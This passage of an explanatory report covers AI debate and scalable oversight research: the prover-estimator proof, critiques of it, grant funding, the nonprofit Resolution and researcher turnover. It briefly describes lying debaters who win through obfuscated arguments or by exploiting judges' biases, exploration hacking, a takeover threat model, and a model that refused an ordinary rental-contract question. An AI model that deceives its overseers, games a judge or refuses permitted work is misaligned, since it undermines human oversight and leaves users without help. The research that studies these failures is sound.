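The first version's main theorem contained an error. Bob estimated the probability of each subclaim as if he knew whether the earlier ones were true, and the definition of stability used those conditional probabilities. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the unconditional probability of each subclaim. Three theorists from outside AISI and DeepMind, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error and joined as authors. The acknowledgments credit other funders for Li and Xun, so it is unclear whether the correction resulted from AISI's grants.

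The revised *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any strategy a lying prover (Alice) uses, some estimator (Bob) can keep her winnings low with not much more computing power than she has. But the proof constructs this Bob using the correct answers, which would take exponential computing power to compute, so in practice training would have to find him. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a judge can still get individual ones wrong.

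"Not much more computing power" also depends on how many subclaims Alice makes at once. With $q$ subclaims, the bound on Bob's work contains the factor

$$2^{3q}$$

which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. My ten-part examples would therefore be impractical if Bob really needed that much. Developers would have to use a few subclaims per round and more rounds.

Theorists are still working on the stability condition. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) proposes another debate protocol and studies the condition under the name fractional block sensitivity, which mathematicians already used to measure how easily changing a yes-or-no function's inputs can flip its output.

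### Barnes's objections

Barnes, who had encountered obfuscated arguments in OpenAI's physics debates, commented on the June 2025 announcement. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title misleading and believed it would change in the next version. The 2026 revision kept the title, though its text refers to mitigating the problem.

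Barnes's main objection was that the protocol solves only the easier half of the problem, which is stopping liars from winning with obfuscated arguments. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated had always achieved that. She had wanted a way to tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one when both are long and fragile, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post. The table above illustrates the difficulty, since Bob gives 90% both to every part of the faulty program and to every step of the correct proof.

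She also considered stability a strong requirement because it rules out arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Her own physics debates may have gone wrong partly because the honest debaters didn't look for independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable. She saw two remaining hopes. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or someone might find a protocol that recognizes when debaters could quickly tell which part of an argument contains a flaw.

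Irving agreed with her first comment. He thought oversight experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, which left too little experimental work on its details. Pfau mildly disagreed, asking why the result shouldn't change people's minds, since most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not seen them as only a threat to honest arguments. Barnes replied that she had always seen them that way.

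To handle the limitation, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical claims as computer-checked proofs and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence, as in much of science. They call it an optimistic hope that all important problems fall into one of these two groups. Software might be a difficult case, since one wrong line can break a program, though the prover could support its claim with many overlapping tests.

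Other readers raised problems that stability doesn't address. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol requires Bob to know what Alice knows, which is plausible if both are copies of the same model but not if Alice is much stronger. Charlie Steiner asked about judges who always rate cheerful claims as likely and gloomy ones as unlikely. Alice could choose subclaims that exploit this bias. Irving said that such a bias can make even the full procedure give wrong answers. He was particularly worried about using these methods to automate safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

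The team proposes to assume that judges are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions, and to design a protocol that reports uncertainty whenever those errors could change the answer. This is still a big assumption about people, but it is weaker than assuming that their mistakes are random.

### Experiments planned and run

In its agenda, the team called for researchers to try prover-estimator debate with people or current models, measure whether small changes in the answers to subclaims upset the result, and build a set of questions to reveal whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice. It also wanted models deliberately trained to exploration hack, so that researchers could test ways of catching them.

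Pfau suggested questions such as whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. The dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to explain why one proof is more natural than another. Such questions would test whether stable arguments exist for matters of taste, which the safety case requires if debate is used to supervise research.

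Barnes wanted human experiments to use well-trained judges who study each case closely, and to set a high standard of success, such as getting the right answer almost every time. If researchers only try to show a statistically significant improvement over a baseline, they need many cases and end up treating each one superficially. Irving agreed, and said he had made the same point to Pfau a few weeks earlier.

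The 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper reports no experiments. Its recommendations for experimenters include giving the two debaters different jobs and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Hannah Guan and Charles Hou of Harvard report what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol. If it was the first, the Alignment Team had not already published one. Guan and Hou trained two copies of a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 1B, to play Alice and Bob on questions about the QuALITY stories, updating Bob in every round of training and Alice in every fifth. Larger models from OpenAI and Google stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou report that the debaters consistently failed to learn truthful reasoning, and instead exploited Bob's weaknesses or settled into uninformative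 play. They conclude that even if a game rewards honesty in theory, ordinary training may never reach the honest strategy.

That is the gap in the safety case's first claim, but Guan and Hou's experiment is weak evidence that the gap can't be closed. A model with one billion parameters is tiny by current standards and may be unable to break down a long story into useful subclaims. In some of the debates before training, Bob didn't even produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained Bob to match the larger models' verdicts on individual subclaims, whereas the protocol rewards Bob according to how the debate goes. They also wrongly describe the original debate theorem as a result about debaters with limited computing power, when it requires debaters with unlimited computing power. DeepMind's 2026 debate training on mathematics problems was more careful and more encouraging, but it used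 a different protocol.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's first grants for this kind of work came from a Challenge Fund, which offered academics and nonprofits up to £200,000. In the summer of 2025 the institute launched a larger program, the Alignment Project. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* describes it as a £15 million global fund. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million, and the project also offered computing power and advice from AISI's Alignment Team. The plan was to recruit people who had never worked on alignment, and for the theorists among them, the advice might matter as much as the money.

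The fund had grown to £27 million by February 20, 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, less than two years after it disbanded its Superalignment team. Microsoft and others also supported the fund. On the same day, the government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. If the whole fund went to these projects, each would receive an average of £450,000, enough to pay a few researchers for a few years but not to build a large team.

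Four of the projects were Canadian. They would receive up to $165,000 a year through Canada's AI safety institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, according to Brooks (2026), *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. The coalition behind the project also includes Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

The share of this money that supports scalable oversight is unclear. The project's home page gives no breakdown by subject, and the fund covers alignment research in general, including learning theory and reinforcement learning. Some of that work could still fill gaps in the debate safety case, since learning theory might help detect exploration hacking. The 60 grants therefore can't all be counted as new debate projects, but counting only those with "debate" in the title would miss some relevant ones.

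The home page lists no research results from the grants either. The government announced the grants only in February 2026, so few projects would have had time to finish by October. AISI's broader assumption, that many separate researchers can fill the gaps faster than one small team, is still untested.

In its February announcement, the government also said that a second round of grants was due to open. By August, the project's home page had a notice that applications were closed and that AISI was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason. Irving and others had launched Resolution, the nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Team, in June.

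## Resolution, the nonprofit founded from the UK team in 2026

In May 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving AISI. In an interview published in August, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he left because it was better for his partner to be back in the US. London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the two places where he could do his work, so he was moving to the Bay Area.

In June he and colleagues from the Alignment Team joined with Timaeus, a small research group, to launch a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, because a friend and former colleague had launched a software verification startup called Sequent about a month before them.

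Timaeus works on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. Daniel Murfet, its head of research, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on it. The founders from AISI include Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, who led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. AISI lost its chief scientist, a co-author of its debate safety case and a manager of its grant program at about the same time, along with other members of the Alignment Team. Irving's family reasons don't explain why the others left.

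The founders first hoped to raise $100–150 million. In July, Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million. It had previously helped pay for New York University's debate work. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

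Much of this money is probably for computing. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed an operations job at Resolution with a salary of $198,000. If the average employee cost twice that, 80 people would cost about $32 million a year, and the base amount alone would cover that for more than three years.

### Why one large organization

The founders want 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff by mid-2028. They argue that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train frontier models, and that small nonprofits would struggle to build the tools for automating research. AI companies may also refuse to share their strongest models with outsiders who can't keep them secure. One large organization can spread the cost of that security over many projects.

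They also expect the research areas to fill one another's gaps. Murfet's field might show when in training a developer can best influence a model, but not what behavior to aim for. Scalable oversight could supply that target, but its designers need to know which shortcuts a model is likely to learn. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times before it arrives.

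To keep some of the advantages of small teams, a handful of research directors reporting to Irving will choose their own directions and hire their own people.

Resolution concedes that it may compete with other new groups for the same few experienced researchers, and it doesn't currently plan to take on people who need a lot of mentoring. Some of its 40 to 80 people may therefore come from other alignment teams. AISI's grants were meant to bring newcomers into the field, and Irving describes Resolution as a shift from that approach toward machines.

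The schedule is also tight by the founders' own estimates. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years but could take ten. If it arrives that soon, Resolution might reach full size just as its results are needed. The job listing describes Resolution as growing to more than 60 people in six months, which would help, but an AI system wrote that summary and it may be wrong.

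Joining an AI company would have given the founders easier access to models. They stayed outside partly because "we might need to yell" if they find that alignment is harder than the companies think. Jack Clark welcomed this independence in *Import AI 461*, although he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies they might need to warn. Irving later said the phrase wrongly suggested a single warning at the end. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles as it finds them and to celebrate them as much as successes. Complexity theorists already do this, he said, and some of their most famous results show that whole families of proof techniques can't settle the field's central question.

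### What experiments on today's models can miss

Irving's case for theory comes from a disagreement with Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei argued that if you train a model on plenty of good behavior and then scale it up, the good behavior will generalize. Irving expected a sudden change somewhere between human and superhuman ability, and none of today's data comes from beyond that point.

Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, DeepMind's 2022 chatbot. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, then trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it would also write horribly racist poems. Tom Reed, the interviewer, objected that a much more capable model would surely see that the rule covers poems too. Irving replied that Claude Fable, a 2026 model, had recently refused to help with his rental contract because it mistook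 his question for a cyberattack. He agreed that generalization may improve as models do, but thought companies were relying on it too much. Two anecdotes aren't enough to establish how fast generalization improves, and in the second the model was too careful rather than dangerous.

Irving's better evidence is about weak judges. If developers train a Go program only to beat one weak opponent, it learns tricks that work on that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a strong amateur Go player, said his game gets worse when he plays too many weak players. A human supervising a superhuman system is in the weak opponent's position. DeepMind's Alice, a language model, showed the same effect when it learned to impress a fixed judge while its mathematics got worse.

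Researchers can't experiment on superintelligence yet, so they need substitutes. Companies use the strongest models they have. Resolution plans to use mathematical models of superhuman systems and small experiments designed to reproduce specific problems such systems would cause.

Resolution's mathematical work aims at what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low if developers train for long enough on enough data. Researchers have proved results like this for some simple learning algorithms. No one has done so for neural networks, and the founders don't expect to. They plan instead to prove theorems under assumptions about training, then try to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

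AISI's safety case also lacks evidence that real training gets that close. A guarantee that assumes training succeeds doesn't provide it, so the plan depends heavily on the experiments that go with the proofs.

### Handing the research to machines

The founders cite two signs that AI systems can now do useful alignment research. Coding agents have improved quickly since late 2025 and can run experiments, and a frontier model recently disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. They think theory is easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof.

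Irving envisions people choosing definitions while AI systems propose conjectures, prove them or look for counterexamples. He wants to define, for example, a simple model of modern training, in which a system learns from human text, generates new data, trains on that data and repeats. If the model reproduced some of the odd behavior seen in real systems, researchers could use it to test training methods on paper. He hopes the mathematics will be shallow, because a good definition might then lead to progress within a year, whereas decades of deep theory would come too late.

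A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe a real AI system. The founders say that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that current models are worse at such judgments than the best people. Anthropic's automated researchers did well on problems with public tests, and proofs give Resolution's agents a similar target, but in both cases a person still has to decide whether the target is the right one. Resolution is "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems are trying to help.

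Reed raised another doubt. If people can't judge superhuman work well enough to make AI systems safe, they shouldn't be able to make them more capable either, so progress should stall before it gets dangerous. Irving answered that the two kinds of failure have different consequences. Suppose each new generation has a 20% chance of turning out weak and a 20% chance of taking over the world. Developers notice a weak model, fix it and try again, but they can't try again after a takeover. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through five generations without one is

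$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

The 20% is only an illustration, but the argument needs just two things: some risk of takeover in each generation, and no second chance.

An AI system that can plan experiments and prove theorems about alignment could do much the same for making models more powerful, so automation could also bring the danger sooner. Irving had the same worry about safety research at AI companies when he left DeepMind. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly, after reviewing each result for possible misuse, and hopes to share its automation tools with similar organizations. Review can keep a dangerous paper from being published, but it would do less to contain a general-purpose research system once several organizations are using it.

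### Where debate fits

The launch announcement lists five research areas.

| Area | What it covers | Link with the other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Debate, amplification and "scientist AI", a proposal for AI that explains the world without acting in it | Can supply a training signal as models outgrow human judges |
| Learning theory | How neural networks learn and generalize | May show whether training can reach a game's honest outcome |
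| Game theory | Designing rules that lead self-interested players to behave well | May show which stable outcomes a game has |
| Heuristic arguments | Working out what a model knows, and how likely rare events are | Produces open problems that complexity theorists elsewhere might solve |
| Personas | Traits that tend to occur together in a model | May show which traits to influence, and when in training |

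Scalable oversight is thus one of the five named areas. In the interview, Irving gave a slightly different list of six, which added agent foundations (the theory of how idealized agents reason) and philosophy. Neither list includes budget shares, and he said the areas need not be the same size. One reader of the announcement asked for research on what goals a powerful AI should have, which the announced list doesn't clearly cover. The founders had said their list was open to change.

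Debate was the basis of AISI's safety case, but at Resolution it is one of three methods in one area of its work. When Reed asked which technique would work, Irving named a combination of scalable oversight, personas and a better understanding of how models learn.

Irving's interest in personas comes from experiments in which training on one kind of behavior changed others. Owain Evans, who had worked on Ought's relay experiment, and his colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to praise dictators. Good behavior seems to spread in a similar way. If researchers understood these links, they might be able to preserve good traits as a model becomes superhuman. Irving added that heavy training can damage the links, and that a superhuman model's traits can't be quite the same as those it learned from human text.

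"We don't have a good solution to this problem," he told 80,000 Hours about obfuscated arguments, a year after he and his co-authors had published prover-estimator debate. He expects the problem could affect any oversight method, including amplification and Constitutional AI, once models are beyond reliable human supervision. He also said he hadn't fully understood it until a couple of years before the interview, although Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, described it in 2020.

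Today's models can't keep up a long debate either. Irving said their accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns, while people can argue for hours. Consistent with this, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that three rounds of debate worked no better than one. Researchers may therefore learn little about debates between superhuman models from experiments with current ones.

Still, Irving thinks a capable opponent can achieve a lot. Robert Moses, who held great power over public works in New York, wrote state bills with clauses that quietly gave him more power. Legislators noticed only after passing them. Irving said that a second Moses, opposed to the first, could have pointed out such clauses before the vote. In the hospital debate, the critic similarly points out one line of code.

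Irving also said that all the leading AI companies already use some version of scalable oversight, along with character training and monitoring. He believes they have trained models partly on AI judgments of the models' own work since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but he said he didn't know for certain, and he has not worked at one of these companies for most of that period. He was also using "scalable oversight" broadly. Having a model grade answers doesn't involve a debate or split a question into parts that a person can check, so his account doesn't show that any of the 2018 proposals has become routine.

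Resolution's early announcements covered its plans, name, funding and jobs. They reported no new research, as might be expected of an organization that was about a month old when it received its grant. It was still recruiting in September, when its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* advertised a job in one of the areas outside its original five.

### What remains at AISI

The 60 projects in AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* don't depend on Irving being at AISI, but some grantees had expected advice from the Alignment Team as well as money. It is unclear how many of the team's researchers stayed, who leads them now, whether they are hiring, or whether the second round of grants went ahead before applications closed.

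When Reed asked what AISI should do in the years before superintelligence, Irving named testing for misuse, work on safeguards and loss of control, and advice to policymakers. He did not mention debate or alignment theory. He was giving his opinion as a former employee, not describing AISI's plan, but his list resembles the work most of its technical staff were doing when he arrived in 2024.

He also said AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones, who could give more experienced advice. He urged safety researchers at AI companies to consider government jobs, arguing that the companies already have many people like them.

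## How many people did the work, and how often they moved

OpenAI's two reports on its human debates credit people by name and role. For late 2019, Barnes and colleagues list Barnes, Christiano, Ouyang and Irving as the main researchers. They also thank eight people for ideas, feedback or conversations, four contractors who took part in debates, and someone who formatted the post. For 2020, Barnes and Christiano list only themselves as researchers. They credit six people with substantial help, thank seven for comments or conversations, and name four contractors.

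The number of lead researchers fell from four to two between the reports, while the number of people named rose from 17 to 19. The 2020 project had two people counting only the leads, eight with the six main helpers, and 19 with everyone named. Seven people appear in both reports, some in different roles. Irving went from leading the work to commenting on drafts, and Chris Painter went from contractor to main helper.

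### Counting authors

Seven people wrote OpenAI's five main early publications on debate and amplification, which were the two original papers, the call for social scientists and the two debate reports. The seven were Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell, Barnes, Christiano, Irving, Ouyang and Buck Shlegeris. Of the 14 author credits, Christiano has four and Irving has three.

Author lists grew once researchers could experiment on language models. OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper has twelve authors, and the study of debates between more persuasive models has ten. DeepMind's 2024 and 2026 papers on debate experiments have eleven authors each, four of whom worked on both, for a total of 18 people. Teams working on debate theory stayed much smaller. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras wrote both the 2023 and the 2025 protocol papers, and three more authors joined them only for the correction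 to the 2025 paper.

Many of the same people also helped one another across institutions. In his 2023 slides on work at NYU and Anthropic, Bowman thanks 51 people for contributions or advice. Six of them also appear in OpenAI's debate reports: Askell, Barnes, Christiano, Irving, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler. Irving was at DeepMind at the time, and Jan Leike, who is also on Bowman's list, was at OpenAI. Adding up each group's helpers would therefore count some people several times.

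Author lists don't show how much time each person spent on scalable oversight. Irving's team at DeepMind, for example, also worked on the safety of existing language models, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a profile by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero. Author lists also usually leave out paid debaters and judges, who appear in the acknowledgments, if at all.

Unpublished work is missing too. DeepMind's latest debate experiments, for example, had no public author list until the paper came out in August 2026. Some work at OpenAI may never have been published. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI.

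### Estimates of full-time staff

The figures below count different things, so they don't form a single series. FTE means full-time equivalent.

| When | Group or subject | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | OpenAI debate experiments | 4 | Lead researchers |
| 2020 | OpenAI debate experiments | 2 | Lead researchers |
| 2022–2024 | Bowman's NYU group | 5 FTE | Outside estimate |
| July 2023 | OpenAI Superalignment | About 20 | Team members |
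| May 2024 | OpenAI Superalignment | About 25 | Members when OpenAI disbanded the team |
| August 2024 | DeepMind AGI safety, all subjects | 30–50 | Depends on who counts as a member |
| 2024 | Weak-to-strong generalization, all institutions | 10–50 FTE | Outside estimate |
| 2024 | Supervising AIs that improve AIs, all institutions | 1–10 FTE | Outside estimate |
| 2025 | Weak-to-strong generalization, all institutions | 2–20 FTE | Outside estimate |
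| 2025 | Supervising AIs that improve AIs, all institutions | 1–10 FTE | Outside estimate |
| 2025 | Asymptotic guarantees, mainly at AISI | 5–10 FTE | Outside estimate |

The staffing estimates for whole subjects come from two editions of an annual list of safety research, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Its compilers warn that they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and use only public information. They spent about an hour on each entry in the 2024 edition and about two hours on each in the 2025 edition, which was a project of Arb Research. After the 2024 edition put one researcher's project at 1–10 full-time equivalents, the researcher replied that the right number was two.

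Neither edition gives an FTE estimate for debate. The 2024 edition has a question mark for debate at Google and another for Bowman and Ethan Perez's work at Anthropic. The 2025 edition lists Rohin Shah, Brown-Cohen, Piliouras and Benjamin Hilton of AISI under debate.

The other entries overlap. In 2024 the compilers listed DeepMind's study of weak judges under both weak-to-strong generalization and supervising AIs that improve AIs. In 2025 they listed AISI's debate safety case under both debate and asymptotic guarantees. The three 2025 estimates in the table add up to 8 to 40 FTE, but this total may count some people twice and leaves out anyone who worked only on debate.

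Weak-to-strong generalization seems to have shrunk after OpenAI disbanded Superalignment. The estimate fell from 10–50 FTE in 2024 to 2–20 in 2025, and only Nora Belrose was still listed of the eight people named in 2024, who had included Leike and Collin Burns. But the two ranges overlap, and the compilers list only "some names", so the real decline could be small. The 2024 edition also estimated 10–50 FTE for OpenAI's Superalignment research, although the team had existed for less than half of that year. In 2025 Arb Research found no named successor to the team.

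*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the whole technical AI safety field had about 300 FTE in 2022 and 600 in 2025. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay calling for a much larger effort to align superhuman systems, also gives 300 as a plausible figure. If scalable oversight had 8 to 40 FTE in 2025, it made up about 1% to 7% of the field, not counting the missing debate researchers.

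The analyst found organizations with an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked on safety. The estimate for OpenAI was 15 FTE, close to Kokotajlo's count of about 16 people in August 2024. But the spreadsheet lists the training organization Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. A commenter who does safety research at a university objected that the method misses many people like him, because they don't work for an organization that calls itself an AI safety group. The analysis has no category for scalable oversight and mostly puts it under "misc".

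### Eight people and their moves

The table lists the oversight posts of eight central people. Each stay starts in the first year with public evidence of the person's oversight work there, and ends when they left the post or stopped that work.

| Person | Oversight post | Years | Next post | In the field afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | 2018–2020 | DeepMind | Yes |
| | DeepMind | 2020–2024 | AISI | Yes |
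| | AISI | 2024–2026 | Resolution | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | 2018–2021 | Alignment Research Center | Yes, in other alignment research |
| Elizabeth Barnes | OpenAI | 2019–2021 | METR, which tests what AI systems can do | In AI safety, but not oversight |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | 2018–2021 | OpenAI | Yes |
| | OpenAI | 2021–2024 | Anthropic | Yes |
| Samuel Bowman | NYU | 2022–2024 | Anthropic | Yes, with a broader remit |
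| Julian Michael | NYU | 2023–2024 | Scale AI, then Meta | Yes, with debate among his interests |
| Jacob Pfau | AISI | 2025–2026 | Resolution | Yes |
| Jonah Brown-Cohen | DeepMind | Since 2023 | No known move | Yes |

Of the ten completed stays, two lasted one year, four lasted two years, three lasted three years and one lasted four years. The median is two years and the mean is 2.3. Repairing the original debate theorem took five years, longer than any of these stays.

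Some stays were longer than the calculation shows. Pfau may well have joined AISI before his April 2025 talk, the first dated evidence of his work there. The calculation also leaves out unfinished stays, which makes the typical stay look shorter than it is. Leike has been at Anthropic since May 2024. Brown-Cohen wrote his first debate paper at DeepMind in 2023 and was still there in April 2025, when *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) listed him as a core contributor.

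All eight stayed in AI safety, and most kept working on oversight or closely related problems, so their moves hurt individual teams more than the field. But the eight were chosen from people who became well known for this work, and a list like that is less likely to include those who left for good. Ouyang, for example, was a main researcher on the 2019 debates and then turned to training language models to follow instructions.

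### Compared with interpretability

In 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, the first edition of the annual list, guessed that 80 full-time equivalents worked on the main branch of interpretability, which tries to reconstruct the algorithms that neural networks have learned. Superalignment had about 20 people that July. The review also described the big AI companies as "betting the farm on scalable oversight", which suggests that oversight was more prominent in their plans than in their staffing.

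The 2025 edition divides interpretability into more than a dozen subjects. One of them, sparse coding, is a technique for breaking a network's internal activity down into simpler features. It has an estimated 50 to 100 FTE and 44 listed publications. Four oversight subjects (debate, weak-to-strong generalization, supervising AIs that improve AIs, and asymptotic guarantees) together have less than half as many, with 19 publications after excluding three duplicate listings.

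The field growth analysis also suggests that interpretability had far more people than scalable oversight. It lists ten interpretability organizations with 122 FTE, but that includes all 40 people at Anthropic, where Leike and Bowman work on other things. Without Anthropic the total is 82. Both totals are imprecise, and they leave out interpretability researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI because the analyst put each company under a single heading.

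Some interpretability researchers also moved. The 2023 review lists seven people under the main branch of interpretability. Goldman reported that two of them, Steven Bills and William Saunders, had left OpenAI by August 2024. Four of the seven are listed under interpretability again in the 2025 review: Chris Olah, Lee Sharkey, Neel Nanda and Leo Gao. Of the eight people listed under weak-to-strong generalization in 2024, one was still listed there a year later, as were all three people listed under debate at Google. These numbers are too small to show that researchers were more likely to stay in interpretability.

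New employers may matter more. Six of the ten interpretability organizations in the growth analysis started in 2024, and none had closed by September 2025. Someone who left one of them could choose among several others, whereas the eight oversight researchers mostly moved among a handful of institutions. Interpretability was also easier for newcomers to enter. The 2023 review calls it an excellent way into the field, with many projects already laid out for beginners, and suggests with low confidence that it probably had enough people by then.

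A research topic can also disappear while the people who worked on it stay in the field. The lead compiler of the 2023 review wrote that active alignment research had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. Debate has lasted well by the field's standards. It dates from 2018, and researchers at DeepMind and AISI were still working on it seven years later.

### Teams that ended, changed or carried on

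Two of the oversight teams ended when their leaders left. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment after Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned, and the growth analysis lists Bowman's NYU group as closed in 2024, the year he stopped leading it. A group of five around one professor is fragile, but a larger team can also close if its company stops supporting it, as Superalignment did with five times as many people.

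Other teams changed direction, which a table of job moves may not show. Andreas Stuhlmüller led Ought throughout its experiments with human participants and went on to run Elicit, the company that took on most of Ought's staff. The factored cognition experiments ended without many people having to leave. At Anthropic, Bowman and Leike both stayed while the company's published oversight work shifted from debate toward automated research. Barnes and Christiano were still at OpenAI when they switched from human debates to theory.

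DeepMind's oversight research continued after two of its leaders left. After Leike left in 2021, Irving's team carried on with other methods. When Irving left in 2024, DeepMind already had other experienced people working on debate, and it kept funding the work. Brown-Cohen stayed to work on the theory, and some of the people who ran the 2024 experiments also worked on the 2026 study. Shah was still leading the wider AGI safety team when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025.

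At AISI, by contrast, it isn't clear who could take over the debate research from Irving, Pfau and the colleagues who left in 2026.

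## Do turnover and thin staffing explain the slow pace?

Turnover and thin staffing explain part of the slow pace. Few theorists worked on debate in the early 2020s, which may have delayed one important result by two years or more. Turnover also ended some teams' projects early. But researchers outside those teams have since run into serious obstacles too, and for years language models were too weak for most debate experiments.

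### What counts as progress

Whether the field has been slow depends on what counts as scalable oversight. As *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) points out, people use the term for two things. One is a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, even when the model is superhuman. The other is a check that catches a finished model when it says something false or does something bad.

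| What one counts | In regular use by October 2026? |
|---|---|
| Debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling as a complete training method | No documented case at a frontier company |
| AI feedback in training | Yes, Anthropic says it trains Claude this way |
| Models' critiques of their own work in training | Probably, though Irving says he doesn't know for certain |
| AI monitors that check other AI systems at work | Yes, DeepMind describes some inside Google |

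If the last three rows count, the field has done well. RLHF took about six years to go from an early version for robots and games to common use. Anthropic published Constitutional AI four years after the 2018 proposals. In an online discussion of OpenAI's Superalignment plan, Christiano called methods that split tasks into parts "a core part of the default approach" at all the labs.

An AI grader can't catch its own mistakes, as Kenton and colleagues saw when they trained a model on AI feedback alone. Even so, they think this kind of training "has the potential to become a dominant paradigm" for tasks without an answer key. AI companies have adopted the parts of scalable oversight that are useful now. The 2018 proposals were meant for a later stage, when models are more capable than their graders, and by that standard progress has been slow.

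### When people leave

If turnover were the main cause, work would stop when people leave and start again where they land. The record is mixed.

| Team | Did the work stop because people left? | Did it start again where they went? |
|---|---|---|
| Ought, 2020 | No, its leader stayed and turned to a product | Not applicable |
| OpenAI debates, 2020 | No, Barnes and Christiano ended them before leaving | Irving's DeepMind team published its main debate theory in 2023 |
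| DeepMind, 2021 | Apparently, after Leike left | Yes, at OpenAI |
| DeepMind, 2024 | No, others carried on after Irving left | Yes, at AISI |
| New York University, 2024 | Apparently, after Bowman and Michael left | Not visibly, since Anthropic's published work moved away from debate |
| OpenAI Superalignment, 2024 | Largely, though the shortage of chips came first | Partly, at Anthropic |

Departures seem to have stopped the work in three of the six cases. In a fourth, Irving's move from DeepMind to AISI left the field with two teams working on debate instead of one.

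Irving thinks safety researchers at AI companies overestimate how much their projects depend on them. He told 80,000 Hours that if a researcher left for a government job, the company would probably "pick up the slack" to some degree. DeepMind did so after he left, but OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. Irving was trying to persuade researchers to move, so he had a reason to play down the harm from leaving.

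Turnover can also cause a field to lose knowledge, which is harder to see. By his own account, Irving didn't fully understand obfuscated arguments until about 2024, long after he, Barnes and Christiano had stopped working together. If they had continued, he would probably have understood the problem sooner. He later helped design the protocol meant to deal with it.

### Problems without people

AISI claimed in May 2025 that well-defined problems in alignment theory were going untouched because too few people worked in the field. Its agenda, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, lists seven theoretical and seven empirical problems from its debate research. AISI said existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

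Theorists in other areas have proved that an unreliable computation can be made reliable if its error rate is below some threshold. In one of the theoretical problems, AISI asks whether something similar holds for fragile arguments in ordinary language. Another problem is that an argument may survive many accidental errors but collapse if a dishonest debater chooses where to put one. AISI suspects that guarding only against deliberate mistakes would require less stability, and wants someone to make this idea precise.

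The same list comes with a warning that many of its problems "are not concrete enough to work on yet". Ten times as many theorists would therefore not have had ten times as much work they could start on. Experienced researchers, who are already scarce, would first have had to make the vague problems concrete.

A reader who doubted that debate would work raised a related objection to one of AISI's problems, which is to find debate rules that still work when human judges make systematic errors. The reader asked what error isn't systematic, if you describe the judge in enough detail. If every error counts as systematic, the problem becomes as large as alignment itself, and a newcomer can't solve it in isolation. AISI's simplified assumption about judges' errors keeps the problem small but may miss some of the ways people go wrong.

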